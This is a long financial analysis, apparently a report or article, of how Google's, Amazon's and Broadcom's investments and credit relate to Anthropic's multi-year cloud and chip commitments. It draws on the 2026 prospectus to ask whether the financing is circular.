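Google and Amazon promised $65 billion in April but put in only $15 billion at first. If Anthropic had collapsed that summer, they would have lost that money and kept the other $50 billion. Venture investors fund much smaller companies in stages in the same way.

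The strength of this protection depends on the undisclosed targets. If one of Amazon's milestones is a certain amount of cloud spending, its later payments depend on how much Anthropic buys, whether or not the purchases make business sense. In May, Rao spoke of the $50 billion as money that would come in.

Google also has more at risk than its shares in Anthropic. Google Cloud probably has to supply about 1.5 gigawatts by itself, which would cost roughly $53 billion to $75 billion to build at the estimated $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Staged payments don't limit that spending. Google could rent the machines to someone else if Anthropic failed, but Anthropic is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak and other tenants are scarce.

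### What each company gains beyond a cloud contract

An ordinary contract would be enough if Anthropic only needed to buy computing that Google had to sell. Defenders of the deals therefore have to explain why Google also invested in Anthropic.

By Rao's account, Anthropic has to order computing capacity long before it knows how much it will need. "You can't just go out and buy a gigawatt of compute" and have it the next week, he said. The capacity that arrives today may reflect a decision made 12 months ago, and small differences in growth compound over that time. A business growing 4 per cent a week is nearly 8 times as large after a year, while one growing 5 per cent a week is almost 13 times as large. Anthropic could go out of business if it orders for the faster growth and gets the slower, and it turns customers away if it does the reverse. Money from selling shares lets it order for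 faster growth and survive slower growth, since it never has to repay shareholders. The technology publication Built In says such deals can also compress months or even years of fundraising and procurement into weeks.

Anthropic also has to worry that Google will put its own computing needs first. Pichai said that Google allocates its scarce capacity by first asking what its own researchers need to train leading models, which compete with Claude. Rao acknowledged that some suppliers might want their computing for themselves, and gave this as a reason to have several. He had pushed Anthropic to look beyond Google soon after he arrived in 2024, according to Muppidi, Pau and Weinberg in *Anthropic’s CFO Wields Power Behind the Scenes*. Owning a stake in Anthropic gives Google a reason to keep supplying it, in addition to any penalties in the contract.

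Google gains a very large outside user for its TPUs. Designing a new chip costs about the same whether Google makes a hundred thousand or a million, so every outside order spreads the cost over more chips. Pichai told investors that selling TPUs to other companies brings economies of scale and helps Google invest in the next generation. Anthropic's use of TPUs is also good publicity for them. Rao recalled that when Anthropic began using TPUs on a large scale, people thought it was crazy not to use Nvidia's chips like everyone else.

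The Next Web suspects that Google also wants to make TPUs so much a part of Anthropic's systems that leaving would be prohibitively expensive. Google may well hope for this, but Anthropic has spent years making that hard to do. Rao says Anthropic can use Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips for any of its main tasks, and may use the same chip to serve customers in the morning and develop models in the evening.

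Google also gains a share in the success of a rival. According to The Next Web, Claude had 32 per cent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software, and Google had set up a "strike team" to catch up with it in coding. When a company picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale, but it may still earn money from the computing behind Claude, and it owns part of Anthropic. Google would lose its investment and a huge customer if Anthropic failed, so The Next Web goes too far when it concludes that Google could lose only by not investing.

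Amazon wanted a showcase for its chips too. In Amazon's April announcement, Jassy said that Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Trainium reflected the progress the two companies had made on chips together. Anthropic's engineers work with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, and influence what it builds next. The ten-year commitment also makes it easier for Jassy to defend Amazon's spending to shareholders. In February he had announced about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, a quarter more than Wall Street expected, and insisted that it wasn't "some sort of quixotic top-line grab", as CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* reported.

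### Two precedents

In 2012 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, was developing two expensive technologies. One used extreme ultraviolet light to print much finer circuits, and the other handled larger silicon wafers. Its three biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought 23 per cent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and promised almost €1.4 billion more for research. The larger wafers never reached commercial production. Chipmakers began using the ultraviolet machines for mass production around 2019, and the most advanced AI chips now depend on them.

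The ASML investments resemble the Anthropic deals in that competitors took non-controlling stakes in the same company to speed up an investment that was risky for one firm to make alone. But ASML's customers were funding their supplier to get machines they wanted, which is strong evidence of demand. Google is a supplier funding its customer, and its investment is evidence only of what the seller hopes. And since ASML didn't fund its customers, its money couldn't come back to it as sales. The ASML case shows that shareholdings between suppliers and customers can help an industry, but it doesn't answer the charge that suppliers are inflating demand.

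General Motors, which Smith's commenter discusses, is a better match because it lent money to its own customers. The commenter rejects the comparison because carmaking is a mature industry, in which loans widen the pool of customers. But General Motors set up its lending arm in 1919, when the industry was young and growing fast, and buying on credit helped make the car a mass product. The more important difference is that General Motors spread its loans over millions of drivers and could repossess the cars, while Google has put its $10 billion into the shares of a single company.

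### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Critics such as Baker don't object to these investments in principle, and Rao admits that buying too much computing could ruin Anthropic. They still disagree on five points:

- Whether the investment is tied to the purchases. Critics infer a tie because the companies announced both together. If Anthropic could have had either without the other, the money goes in a circle only in the sense that a baker's wages do when he buys his own employer's bread.
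- Who pays the bill. Rao points to fast-growing sales, while Zitron expects Anthropic to need investors' money for years.
- Whether the accounts mislead. Roytburg reports that about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 did not come from its products. In the third quarter the effect went the other way. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings and its profit fell 24 per cent, although its operating income rose 30 per cent, as Xinhua reported. The dispute is over whether investors notice the difference, since Alphabet discloses both figures.
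- Who sets the valuation. Defenders credit the outside funds that invest alongside the suppliers, while critics think those funds are following the suppliers' lead. Wang and Chen find substantial support in revenue and profits for the largest listed infrastructure companies, but count highly valued private AI developers among the parts of the market that look like a bubble.
- Who bears the losses. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told the German broadcaster DW that the big providers' strong finances and cash flows limit the near-term risk. Alphabet had $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, but in the second quarter it spent $5.9 billion more than it took in, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*. The research group Epoch AI adds that Google and Broadcom have agreed to absorb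 part of the losses on some data-centre and chip financing if Anthropic or its partner Fluidstack stops paying. Those guarantees make it cheaper to borrow from outside lenders, and they leave Google with more to lose than the price of its shares.

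## How far the investment is tied to the cloud spending

Amazon describes its investment in Anthropic as separate from the two companies' commercial relationship. Critics assume that Anthropic could not have got the money without the cloud contract. The contracts were secret, so outsiders could check neither claim until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits, including its financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the agreements, as Rijo notes, but the filing still shows what most of the money depends on.

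Amazon pays out the rest of its investment as computing capacity arrives, so that money is closely tied to the cloud contract. The rest of Google's investment depends mainly on Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom, which leases TPUs to Anthropic, has promised credit that Anthropic can use only to pay Broadcom. Anthropic's commitments are firmer than those of the three companies, because it owes Google and Amazon a combined total of at least $231 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

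### How the $40 billion and the $25 billion add up

Google signed its financing agreement in March 2026, about a month before it became public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter's guide to the prospectus, describes three parts of the agreement. Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares. It also promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030 if it met certain conditions. Finally, Google got an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public, and any purchase would reduce the $20 billion.

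Because of that reduction, the three parts come to $30 billion, not the $40 billion in the April headlines. The missing $10 billion almost certainly went in through Anthropic's funding round in May. According to the announcement, which GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also published, that round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Some of the other $10 billion could have come from Microsoft, which also had an outstanding commitment to Anthropic. But Google had invested a little over $3 billion before 2026, and its total had reached about $23 billion by the eve of the listing, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google's first block of shares accounts for only $10 billion of that $20 billion increase.

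Amazon's figures are easier to confirm. Its quarterly report lists $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes, made up of $8 billion from earlier years, $5 billion paid in April and $5 billion in the May round. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, quoting Amazon's report from July, puts the amount still available at $15.0 billion. Together with the April and May payments, that adds up to Amazon's $25 billion.

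The 10 + 10 + 20 breakdown of Google's investment was correct until November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. Seven suppliers and other technology companies, including Google, bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale alongside the public one, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed on 20 November. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) had reported no sign in the filing that Google had used its option. But the final prospectus describes Google's $10.0 billion purchase as "its exercise in full of its option", as quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026).

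| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| First purchase, spring 2026 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Funding round, May 2026 | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Shares bought at the listing, November 2026 | $10 billion | None |
| Still available to Anthropic, on conditions | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Total promised in April | $40 billion | $25 billion |

Google's $10 billion purchase in November was therefore part of the $40 billion it promised in April, and adding the two counts the $10 billion twice. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic got the cash sooner and no longer had to meet the conditions attached to it, but lost the right to request the same amount later.

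The March signature also weakens the idea that Anthropic sold Google cheap shares to secure scarce chips. If the two companies fixed the price in March, they used the price investors had paid a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic's value then rose quickly. Amazon signed in April, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue had already passed $30 billion, so trading cheap shares for chips is still a better explanation of Amazon's price than of Google's.

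### What releases the remaining money

Anthropic can draw Amazon's remaining $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each of which depends on a milestone for computing capacity in the companies' commercial agreements. Accounts differ on who has to reach the milestones. Zinner writes that Anthropic does. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, another instalment of the newsletter series, summarises Amazon's quarterly report as saying that the money is released when Amazon meets milestones for delivering capacity.

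The milestones more likely depend on Amazon delivering capacity that Anthropic ordered long ago, since Amazon's own report describes them that way and Rijo also describes the suppliers' terms as depending on how many chips arrive. In that case, the money is closer to help with a bill that will soon be due. If Anthropic instead has to order more capacity to reach a milestone, Amazon is in effect paying its customer to buy. Anthropic redacted the number of units that each step requires.

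On either version, Amazon can't fairly call this $15 billion separate from the commercial relationship. If each step required one gigawatt (an invented figure), Amazon would make $5 billion available at about the time it began charging Anthropic for that gigawatt. The $10 billion that Amazon has already paid doesn't depend on what Amazon delivers. Amazon's offer expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029, while Anthropic's obligations under the cloud contract run until April 2036.

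Google's main condition is a set of targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic blacked out the targets but says it has exceeded them in the past. If a target were $40 billion, again an invented figure, Anthropic could reach it by selling more Claude subscriptions without renting any more chips from Google. The condition is much closer to a venture investor's staged funding than to a rebate on cloud services.

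But Zinner describes a second condition, that Anthropic must also satisfy requirements in "certain third-party compute agreements". The third parties may well include Broadcom, since its lease supplies Anthropic with TPUs that Google designed. In that case, part of Google's investment would depend on a purchase that benefits Google even though Anthropic pays another company. This is a guess, because the details of the condition aren't public, but it is a reason not to treat Google's money as wholly independent of chip sales.

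The two investments would also work differently if Claude's sales fell. Google could defer its payments just as Anthropic found its cloud bills harder to pay. Amazon would still have to release its money as capacity came online, so Anthropic would get help when its costs rose. Amazon's investment, which is more closely tied to computing, may therefore be more dependable for Anthropic.

AMD, another chip maker, uses terms like Amazon's. In a July supply agreement, it promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. AMD bought $2.5 billion of shares early, in the November sale, which counts towards the $5 billion.

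No published description of these agreements includes a requirement that Anthropic spend an investor's cash with that investor. Anthropic could use Google's $10 billion to pay Amazon or its own staff. But Google doesn't need such a requirement, because Anthropic has separately promised to pay Google far more than Google has invested.

### Limits on ownership

The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99 per cent and Amazon's at 12 per cent, though each investor can waive its own cap. Court papers had already revealed Google's cap in 2025, as DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* reported.

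Both companies now own Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but a vote only where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their holders as "primarily strategic business partners". Google owned 13.4 per cent of Anthropic after the listing. If Anthropic drew the last $10 billion at $83 a share, Google would own about 14 per cent, still below its cap.

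Amazon has already run into its limit. It holds old convertible notes with $6.2 billion of principal, which it can exchange for 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Only some of them converted at the listing, because Amazon chose not to waive the cap. If all of them had converted, it would own 23.6 per cent of Anthropic. (Amazon's stake after the listing was 14.6 per cent of the shares outstanding, which is already above 12 per cent. The contract presumably measures the cap against a larger number that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue.)

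The caps limit how much of Anthropic each supplier can own, but not how much money it can put in. If a new payment would take Google or Amazon over its cap, the excess stays in Anthropic as an interest-free loan. Some of the suppliers' money could therefore end up as debt, which matters for the argument that shares are safer than the loans that ruined the telecoms companies.

Amazon's old notes are also tied to its commercial relationship with Anthropic, because when they fall due, Amazon can choose to collect by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If Amazon owed Anthropic $1 billion and Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion on a note, the two debts could cancel out. Amazon has no reason to do this at present, because a note that converts at $3.37 a share is worth about 25 times its principal when the shares cost $83. The option would matter if Anthropic's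 shares became nearly worthless, or if the cap still prevented Amazon from exchanging the notes for shares when they fell due.

Without votes, Google and Amazon have to rely on their contracts for influence. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers a say over when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment, but that nothing so far shows a supplier using such rights to pressure Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus defines principal shareholders and related parties by their voting shares. Google and Amazon therefore don't appear in the sections where a reader would normally look for conflicts of interest. Anthropic discusses the relationships elsewhere, telling investors that its cloud partners are also its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that it can't fully foresee the resulting conflicts.

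### What Anthropic has to spend

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, Lichtenberg reports. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. These average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and about $11 billion for Amazon. Both contracts include a true-up, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

The first version of the prospectus gave Google's minimum as $114.5 billion, and many articles still use that figure. An amended version two weeks later raised it by $6.8 billion but left Amazon's unchanged. Microsoft's minimum also rose. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as $44.9 billion, and the final prospectus gives $47.2 billion. The later versions also updated Anthropic's results from June to September, so new orders over the summer may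 explain both increases.

Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic can't end them because it has too few customers or, on the terms that Zinner describes, because Google defers its remaining investment. So although some of the investment depends on computing capacity, Anthropic must pay for the capacity whether or not it receives the investment.

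The start dates suggest that the companies nevertheless negotiated the financing and the cloud commitments together. Google signed the financing agreement in March, and the period for its cloud minimum began in April. Amazon signed in April, and its period began in May. This evidence is circumstantial, since a fast-growing company signs many contracts within a few months, but it fits Anthropic's description of the Amazon investment as one part of a single agreement.

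Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for it. Unlike the $121.3 billion, this figure is an estimate, and the final amount depends on prices, how much capacity the suppliers deliver, how Anthropic deploys it, and whether the parties meet certain conditions. Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. Google is only one of the suppliers, so part of the money will go to other companies.

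These figures are hard to reconcile with an earlier report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years. That would be $40 billion a year, more than twice the average minimum in the prospectus. The filing doesn't show that the report was wrong, or that the $200 billion is the minimum plus some of the later TPU capacity. The $121.3 billion is the least that Anthropic must pay, while the $200 billion could be what the companies expected it to pay. The report may also have included some of the later TPU purchases, or some of the chips that come through Broadcom. Adding the minimum and the TPU estimate gives $246 billion to $271 billion, which is more than $200 billion and combines a binding commitment with a forecast. Zinner, who had used the $200 billion figure before, concludes that the filing doesn't establish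 whether the two numbers cover the same agreements.

The better figure for how much Anthropic owes Google is $121.3 billion, because Anthropic published it in a document for which it is legally liable. Google will probably receive more than that if Claude keeps growing.

### Broadcom's notes

Anthropic receives money from Google and Amazon as cash, which mixes with its other funds, but it never receives Broadcom's $42 billion as cash. Instead, Anthropic pays part of the rent on its chips by giving Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. The agreement forbids Broadcom's credit from taking any other form: "In no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash" (quoted by Rijo). If circular financing means that a supplier's money can only come back to the supplier, Broadcom's credit is the most literal example in the filing.

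An Anthropic subsidiary leases TPU equipment from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years, with a fee due every quarter. Anthropic can pay part of a quarter's fee in cash and issue a note for the rest. The note carries 9 per cent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. The rate rises to 13 per cent for notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and at that rate the debt would reach about $1.90 billion. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in a partner to provide the financing, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

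The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. Rijo puts the total for Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion, and the notes could cover about a quarter of that.

This is vendor financing of the kind that Lucent offered telephone companies. Broadcom could deliver the equipment, wait years for part of the payment, and never receive that part if Anthropic failed. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia had been using its own balance sheet on a massive scale and that Broadcom was having to do the same. On this view, chip makers now compete partly by offering customers credit.

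But $42 billion is the limit of the credit, and Anthropic may never use much of it. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it did not expect to issue any notes before going public. The listing and the private sale then left it with about $117 billion after fees. With that much cash, it has little reason to borrow at 9 per cent with compounding interest, unless it wants to keep the cash for something else or its sales fall well short of expectations. The notes are best understood as a reserve for bad times, but even then they may not be reliable, because Anthropic warns that certain defaults could make a large part of the remaining rent due at once and limit its ability to pay with notes.

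Broadcom has also become a shareholder, buying about $1 billion of shares in the November sale. It has found other lenders for some of the chips. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone committed $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Outsiders provided the money, but Broadcom supports part of the equipment's value.

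### How much of the spending the investments could cover

Older deals between cloud providers and AI developers explicitly tied the investment to cloud spending. A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the earlier partnerships that Google and Amazon had with Anthropic. It found that the developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the Anthropic stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reports.

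A requirement to spend the investment on the provider's cloud matters when the investment is large compared with the cloud bill. If a provider invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on the provider's cloud, the investment pays for all the required spending. By 2026, Anthropic's minimum cloud commitments had grown to several times its suppliers' investments.

| | Google | Amazon |
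|---|---|---|
| Investment promised in April 2026 | $40 billion | $25 billion |
| Paid by the end of November 2026 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum commitment | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Promised investment as a share of the minimum | 33 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Paid investment as a share of the minimum | 25 per cent | 9 per cent |

These percentages rule out the crudest version of the criticism, that the suppliers are simply buying their own products through Anthropic. But they understate the suppliers' importance in the early years, because the investment arrives before the bills. Google paid its $30 billion within about eight months. That would cover Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, which average $16.5 billion a year, for nearly 22 months. It would probably last longer, since the new TPU capacity only starts to arrive in 2027 and Anthropic pays as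 its suppliers deliver. Amazon's $10 billion would cover about 11 months of its average minimum. Critics are therefore right that Google's money could pay Anthropic's Google bill for the next two years, even though it covers only a quarter of the contract.

A ratio also cannot show whether Anthropic would have bought the same capacity without Google's investment. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, which bought no Anthropic shares, offer a rough comparison. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, almost exactly the minimum it agreed to spend with Google.

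The terms are much looser, though, because either company can leave the SpaceX contracts at short notice once their initial periods end, in January and March 2027. Anthropic is bound to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036. The investments may have helped to buy these longer commitments. Alternatively, Google and Amazon may want to be sure of a customer because they have to build new data centres for Anthropic, while SpaceX rents out machines it already has and may want them back for its own AI models. Microsoft's contract favours the second explanation. Microsoft had promised to invest only up to $5 billion before the listing, about a tenth of Anthropic's minimum commitment to it, yet Anthropic is bound to Microsoft until 2033 on much the same terms.

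## Whether investors or customers pay Anthropic's cloud bill

Investors paid for much of Anthropic's computing in 2025, because the computing cost far more than customers were paying for Claude. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid enough to cover the computing and, in cash terms, Anthropic's other running costs. Anthropic raised about $110 billion from investors in the first half of 2026, but it didn't need that money to pay the period's bills.

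### Revenue and costs since the start of 2025

The table compares what customers paid Anthropic with what it spent. Compute here includes running Claude for customers and developing new models.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | $1.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute | about $2.3 billion | about $5.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
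| Other operating costs | about $1.0 billion | over $4 billion | $8.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | over $5.8 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | about 200 per cent | about 150 per cent | 55 per cent | 58 per cent |

The underlying figures come from Anthropic's prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the compute bill for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives it for the third quarter. The amounts marked "about" or "over" are estimates based on growth rates, ratios and annual totals.

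In the first half of 2025, customers' payments covered only half of Anthropic's compute bill, before staff and other costs. The second half was worse in dollar terms. Anthropic's operating loss for the whole year exceeded $8 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Zitron's claim that Anthropic depends on outside money was therefore right for 2025.

Compute costs then fell to 55 per cent of revenue because, as Zinner explains, Anthropic had ordered much of its capacity in advance and revenue grew faster than the cost of that capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million.

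Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Revenue grew 47 per cent, down from 144 per cent in the second quarter, while compute costs grew about 77 per cent. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra compute costs. Anthropic gave two main reasons for the loss in its amended prospectus, Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash costs for matching employees' charitable donations.

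The donation charge is bigger than the $1.5 billion fall in the operating result. Without the charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and share-based pay, shows the effect of the expensive compute more clearly. It fell from 19 to 15 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

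Short-term commitments made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, and the charge of circularity depends partly on who received that money. Google's and Amazon's main contracts with Anthropic run for years, so much of the short-term spending may have gone to other suppliers. SpaceX, which bought no Anthropic shares, could account for up to $3.75 billion of that spending at the $1.25 billion a month agreed in May, if Anthropic counts that contract as short-term.

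Running Claude for customers costs much less than the total compute bill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts that cost at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, when customers paid $16.3 billion. On this measure Anthropic isn't selling Claude below cost, as some critics suspect. At least $6.5 billion of the compute went on other things, mainly developing new models. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that must include other research costs, because it exceeds the entire compute bill.)

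Anthropic can't treat model development as optional, though. More than 80 per cent of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If it stopped training new ones, customers would probably soon move to its rivals. The full compute bill is therefore the fairer figure to compare with revenue.

### How much of the investors' money Anthropic has used

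Anthropic's operating cash flow was $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026. This is the cash that came in from running the business minus the cash that went out, excluding money from investors and the $482 million spent on equipment. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, subtracts the equipment spending to get a free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Over nine months, operating cash flow reached $6.6 billion, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

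A company can have an operating loss and a positive cash flow at the same time if some of its costs don't use cash. Anthropic gave employees $2.2 billion of pay in shares in the first half, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). That is a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning less of the company, but it doesn't help to explain who paid the cloud bill. (Nor do Anthropic's enormous net losses. Of the $42 billion it lost in 2025, $34 billion was an accounting charge, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.)

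Anthropic earned $1.62 billion in the first half, excluding share-based pay and similar costs, so about $2.3 billion of its operating cash flow came from other sources. Some of that was probably interest on its savings, and some may have come from customers paying early or Anthropic paying its bills late. If Google and Amazon were among the suppliers waiting for payment, part of the cash flow was in effect a short-term loan from them, but the headline figures don't show whether this happened.

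By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion, a difference of $9.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that it "has spent very little money", but most of the money had arrived only weeks or months earlier, so Anthropic had hardly had time to spend it.

Anthropic raised about $110 billion in the first half of 2026: $30 billion in February, about $15 billion from Google and Amazon in the spring, and $65 billion in May. That leaves about $31 billion raised in earlier years. At the end of June, Anthropic held $9.4 billion less than the total it had raised, even though the business had added about $3.5 billion since January. It must therefore have used about $13 billion of investors' money by the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because it assumes that no other large sums moved in or out.

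In the third quarter, operations brought in about another $2.7 billion, but cash and short-term investments rose by only about $0.2 billion, to $131.9 billion. The other $2.5 billion or so went on something other than running costs, most likely equipment, since Anthropic has started to buy chips and fit out data centres itself instead of mostly renting them. It is unlikely to keep spending as little on equipment as it did in the first half of 2026.

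### Whether Anthropic could have paid without its suppliers' money

Money is fungible, so once a customer's $100 and Google's $100 are in the same bank account, nobody can say which Anthropic used to pay for computing. Critics can always claim that Google's money went straight back to Google, and defenders that customers paid that bill while Google's money paid for something else.

A better test is whether Anthropic could have paid without the investment. Suppose a student rents a flat from her uncle for $600 a month, and he gives her $500 a month. It doesn't matter whether she pays him with the same banknotes he gave her. If she earns $400 a month, she couldn't afford the flat without him, so he is paying most of the rent he receives. If she earns $2,000, she could pay the rent anyway, and his gift mostly lets her save or spend more on other things.

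Without any investors, Anthropic would have run out of money before 2026. It is less clear whether it could have managed without Google and Amazon if other investors had still contributed. By the end of 2025, Google and Amazon had invested a little over $11 billion and other investors about $20 billion. The other investors' money would have covered the $13 billion that Anthropic used, but $13 billion of that money arrived in a single round in September 2025. Anthropic might not have lasted until then on the roughly $7 billion they had provided earlier. They might also have been warier of a company that Google and Amazon had declined to back.

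Anthropic could have paid its bills in the first half of 2026 without any of the year's new investment. It had about $18 billion left from earlier rounds and a positive cash flow, so it would have finished June with roughly $22 billion. If all the year's investors except Google and Amazon had still invested, it would have had about $100 billion.

But this test covers only bills that Anthropic has already paid, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would have ordered as much capacity for later years without the investments. A company with $22 billion in the bank would have been reckless to promise Google and Amazon at least $231 billion, and its suppliers might not have accepted the promise. As Rao explained in May, money from shareholders lets Anthropic order enough capacity for fast growth and still survive if growth is slow. The investments may have increased Anthropic's orders for later years,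 even though it didn't need the money to pay for the computing it used in 2026.

Whether customers' payments can keep covering the cloud bill depends on growth. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it can meet its commitments only if it wins more customers and its sales keep rising fast. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, it would be $68 billion a year.

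Mowshowitz blames the third-quarter slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and expects growth to pick up again. There was little sign of that by October. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue rose 23 per cent in about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

### Sales through cloud providers

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through businesses that own part of the company. Cloud providers run marketplaces where customers can buy other companies' software and have the charge added to their cloud bill. These marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The share was 11 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which describes a Reuters report on a confidential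 draft of the prospectus.

Suppose a bank that already uses Amazon's cloud buys $100 of Claude usage through it. Amazon adds the $100 to the bank's bill, keeps about $16 as a fee and passes the other $84 to Anthropic. Fees averaged about 16% in 2025, when Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales. At the same rate, its fees for the first half of 2026 would be about $1.3 billion.

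The bank is an outside customer spending its own money, so this sale isn't circular. A sale would be circular if Amazon funded it, for example by giving a start-up free cloud credits that the start-up then spent on Claude. Published accounts of the prospectus don't show how much of the marketplace revenue, if any, comes from such credits.

The fees have caused a separate dispute over the size of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic records the bank's full $100 as revenue and the $16 as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told its investors and employees that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules allow it to record the full amount because it sets the price and provides the service.

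OpenAI's "billions" would be far too high for 2025, when the fees were $351 million, but it is reasonable for 2026. If marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent of the $47 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic reported in May, the fees would be about $3.6 billion a year. The choice of accounting method doesn't affect profit or cash. If Anthropic recorded only what it receives after the fees, its revenue for the first half of 2026 would be about 8 per cent lower, and compute would have cost about 60 per cent of revenue instead of 55.

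Selling through its investors makes Anthropic more dependent on them. At the end of 2025, customers owed it $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 per cent of that, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay Anthropic's income as well as its access to computing capacity. The cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and Anthropic warns that this could influence how they share out computing capacity and how hard they promote Claude.

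### Sales to cloud providers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or to build into their own products, as Zinner notes. The critics' argument fits these sales better. If Amazon pays Anthropic $1 billion for Claude and Anthropic pays Amazon $1 billion for computing, each reports $1 billion of revenue although no outsider has yet paid either company. Unlike the telecoms companies that swapped identical capacity, Amazon and Anthropic each get something they can use. But an investor can't treat the $1 billion Amazon pays as evidence of independent demand unless Amazon's own customers eventually pay for it.

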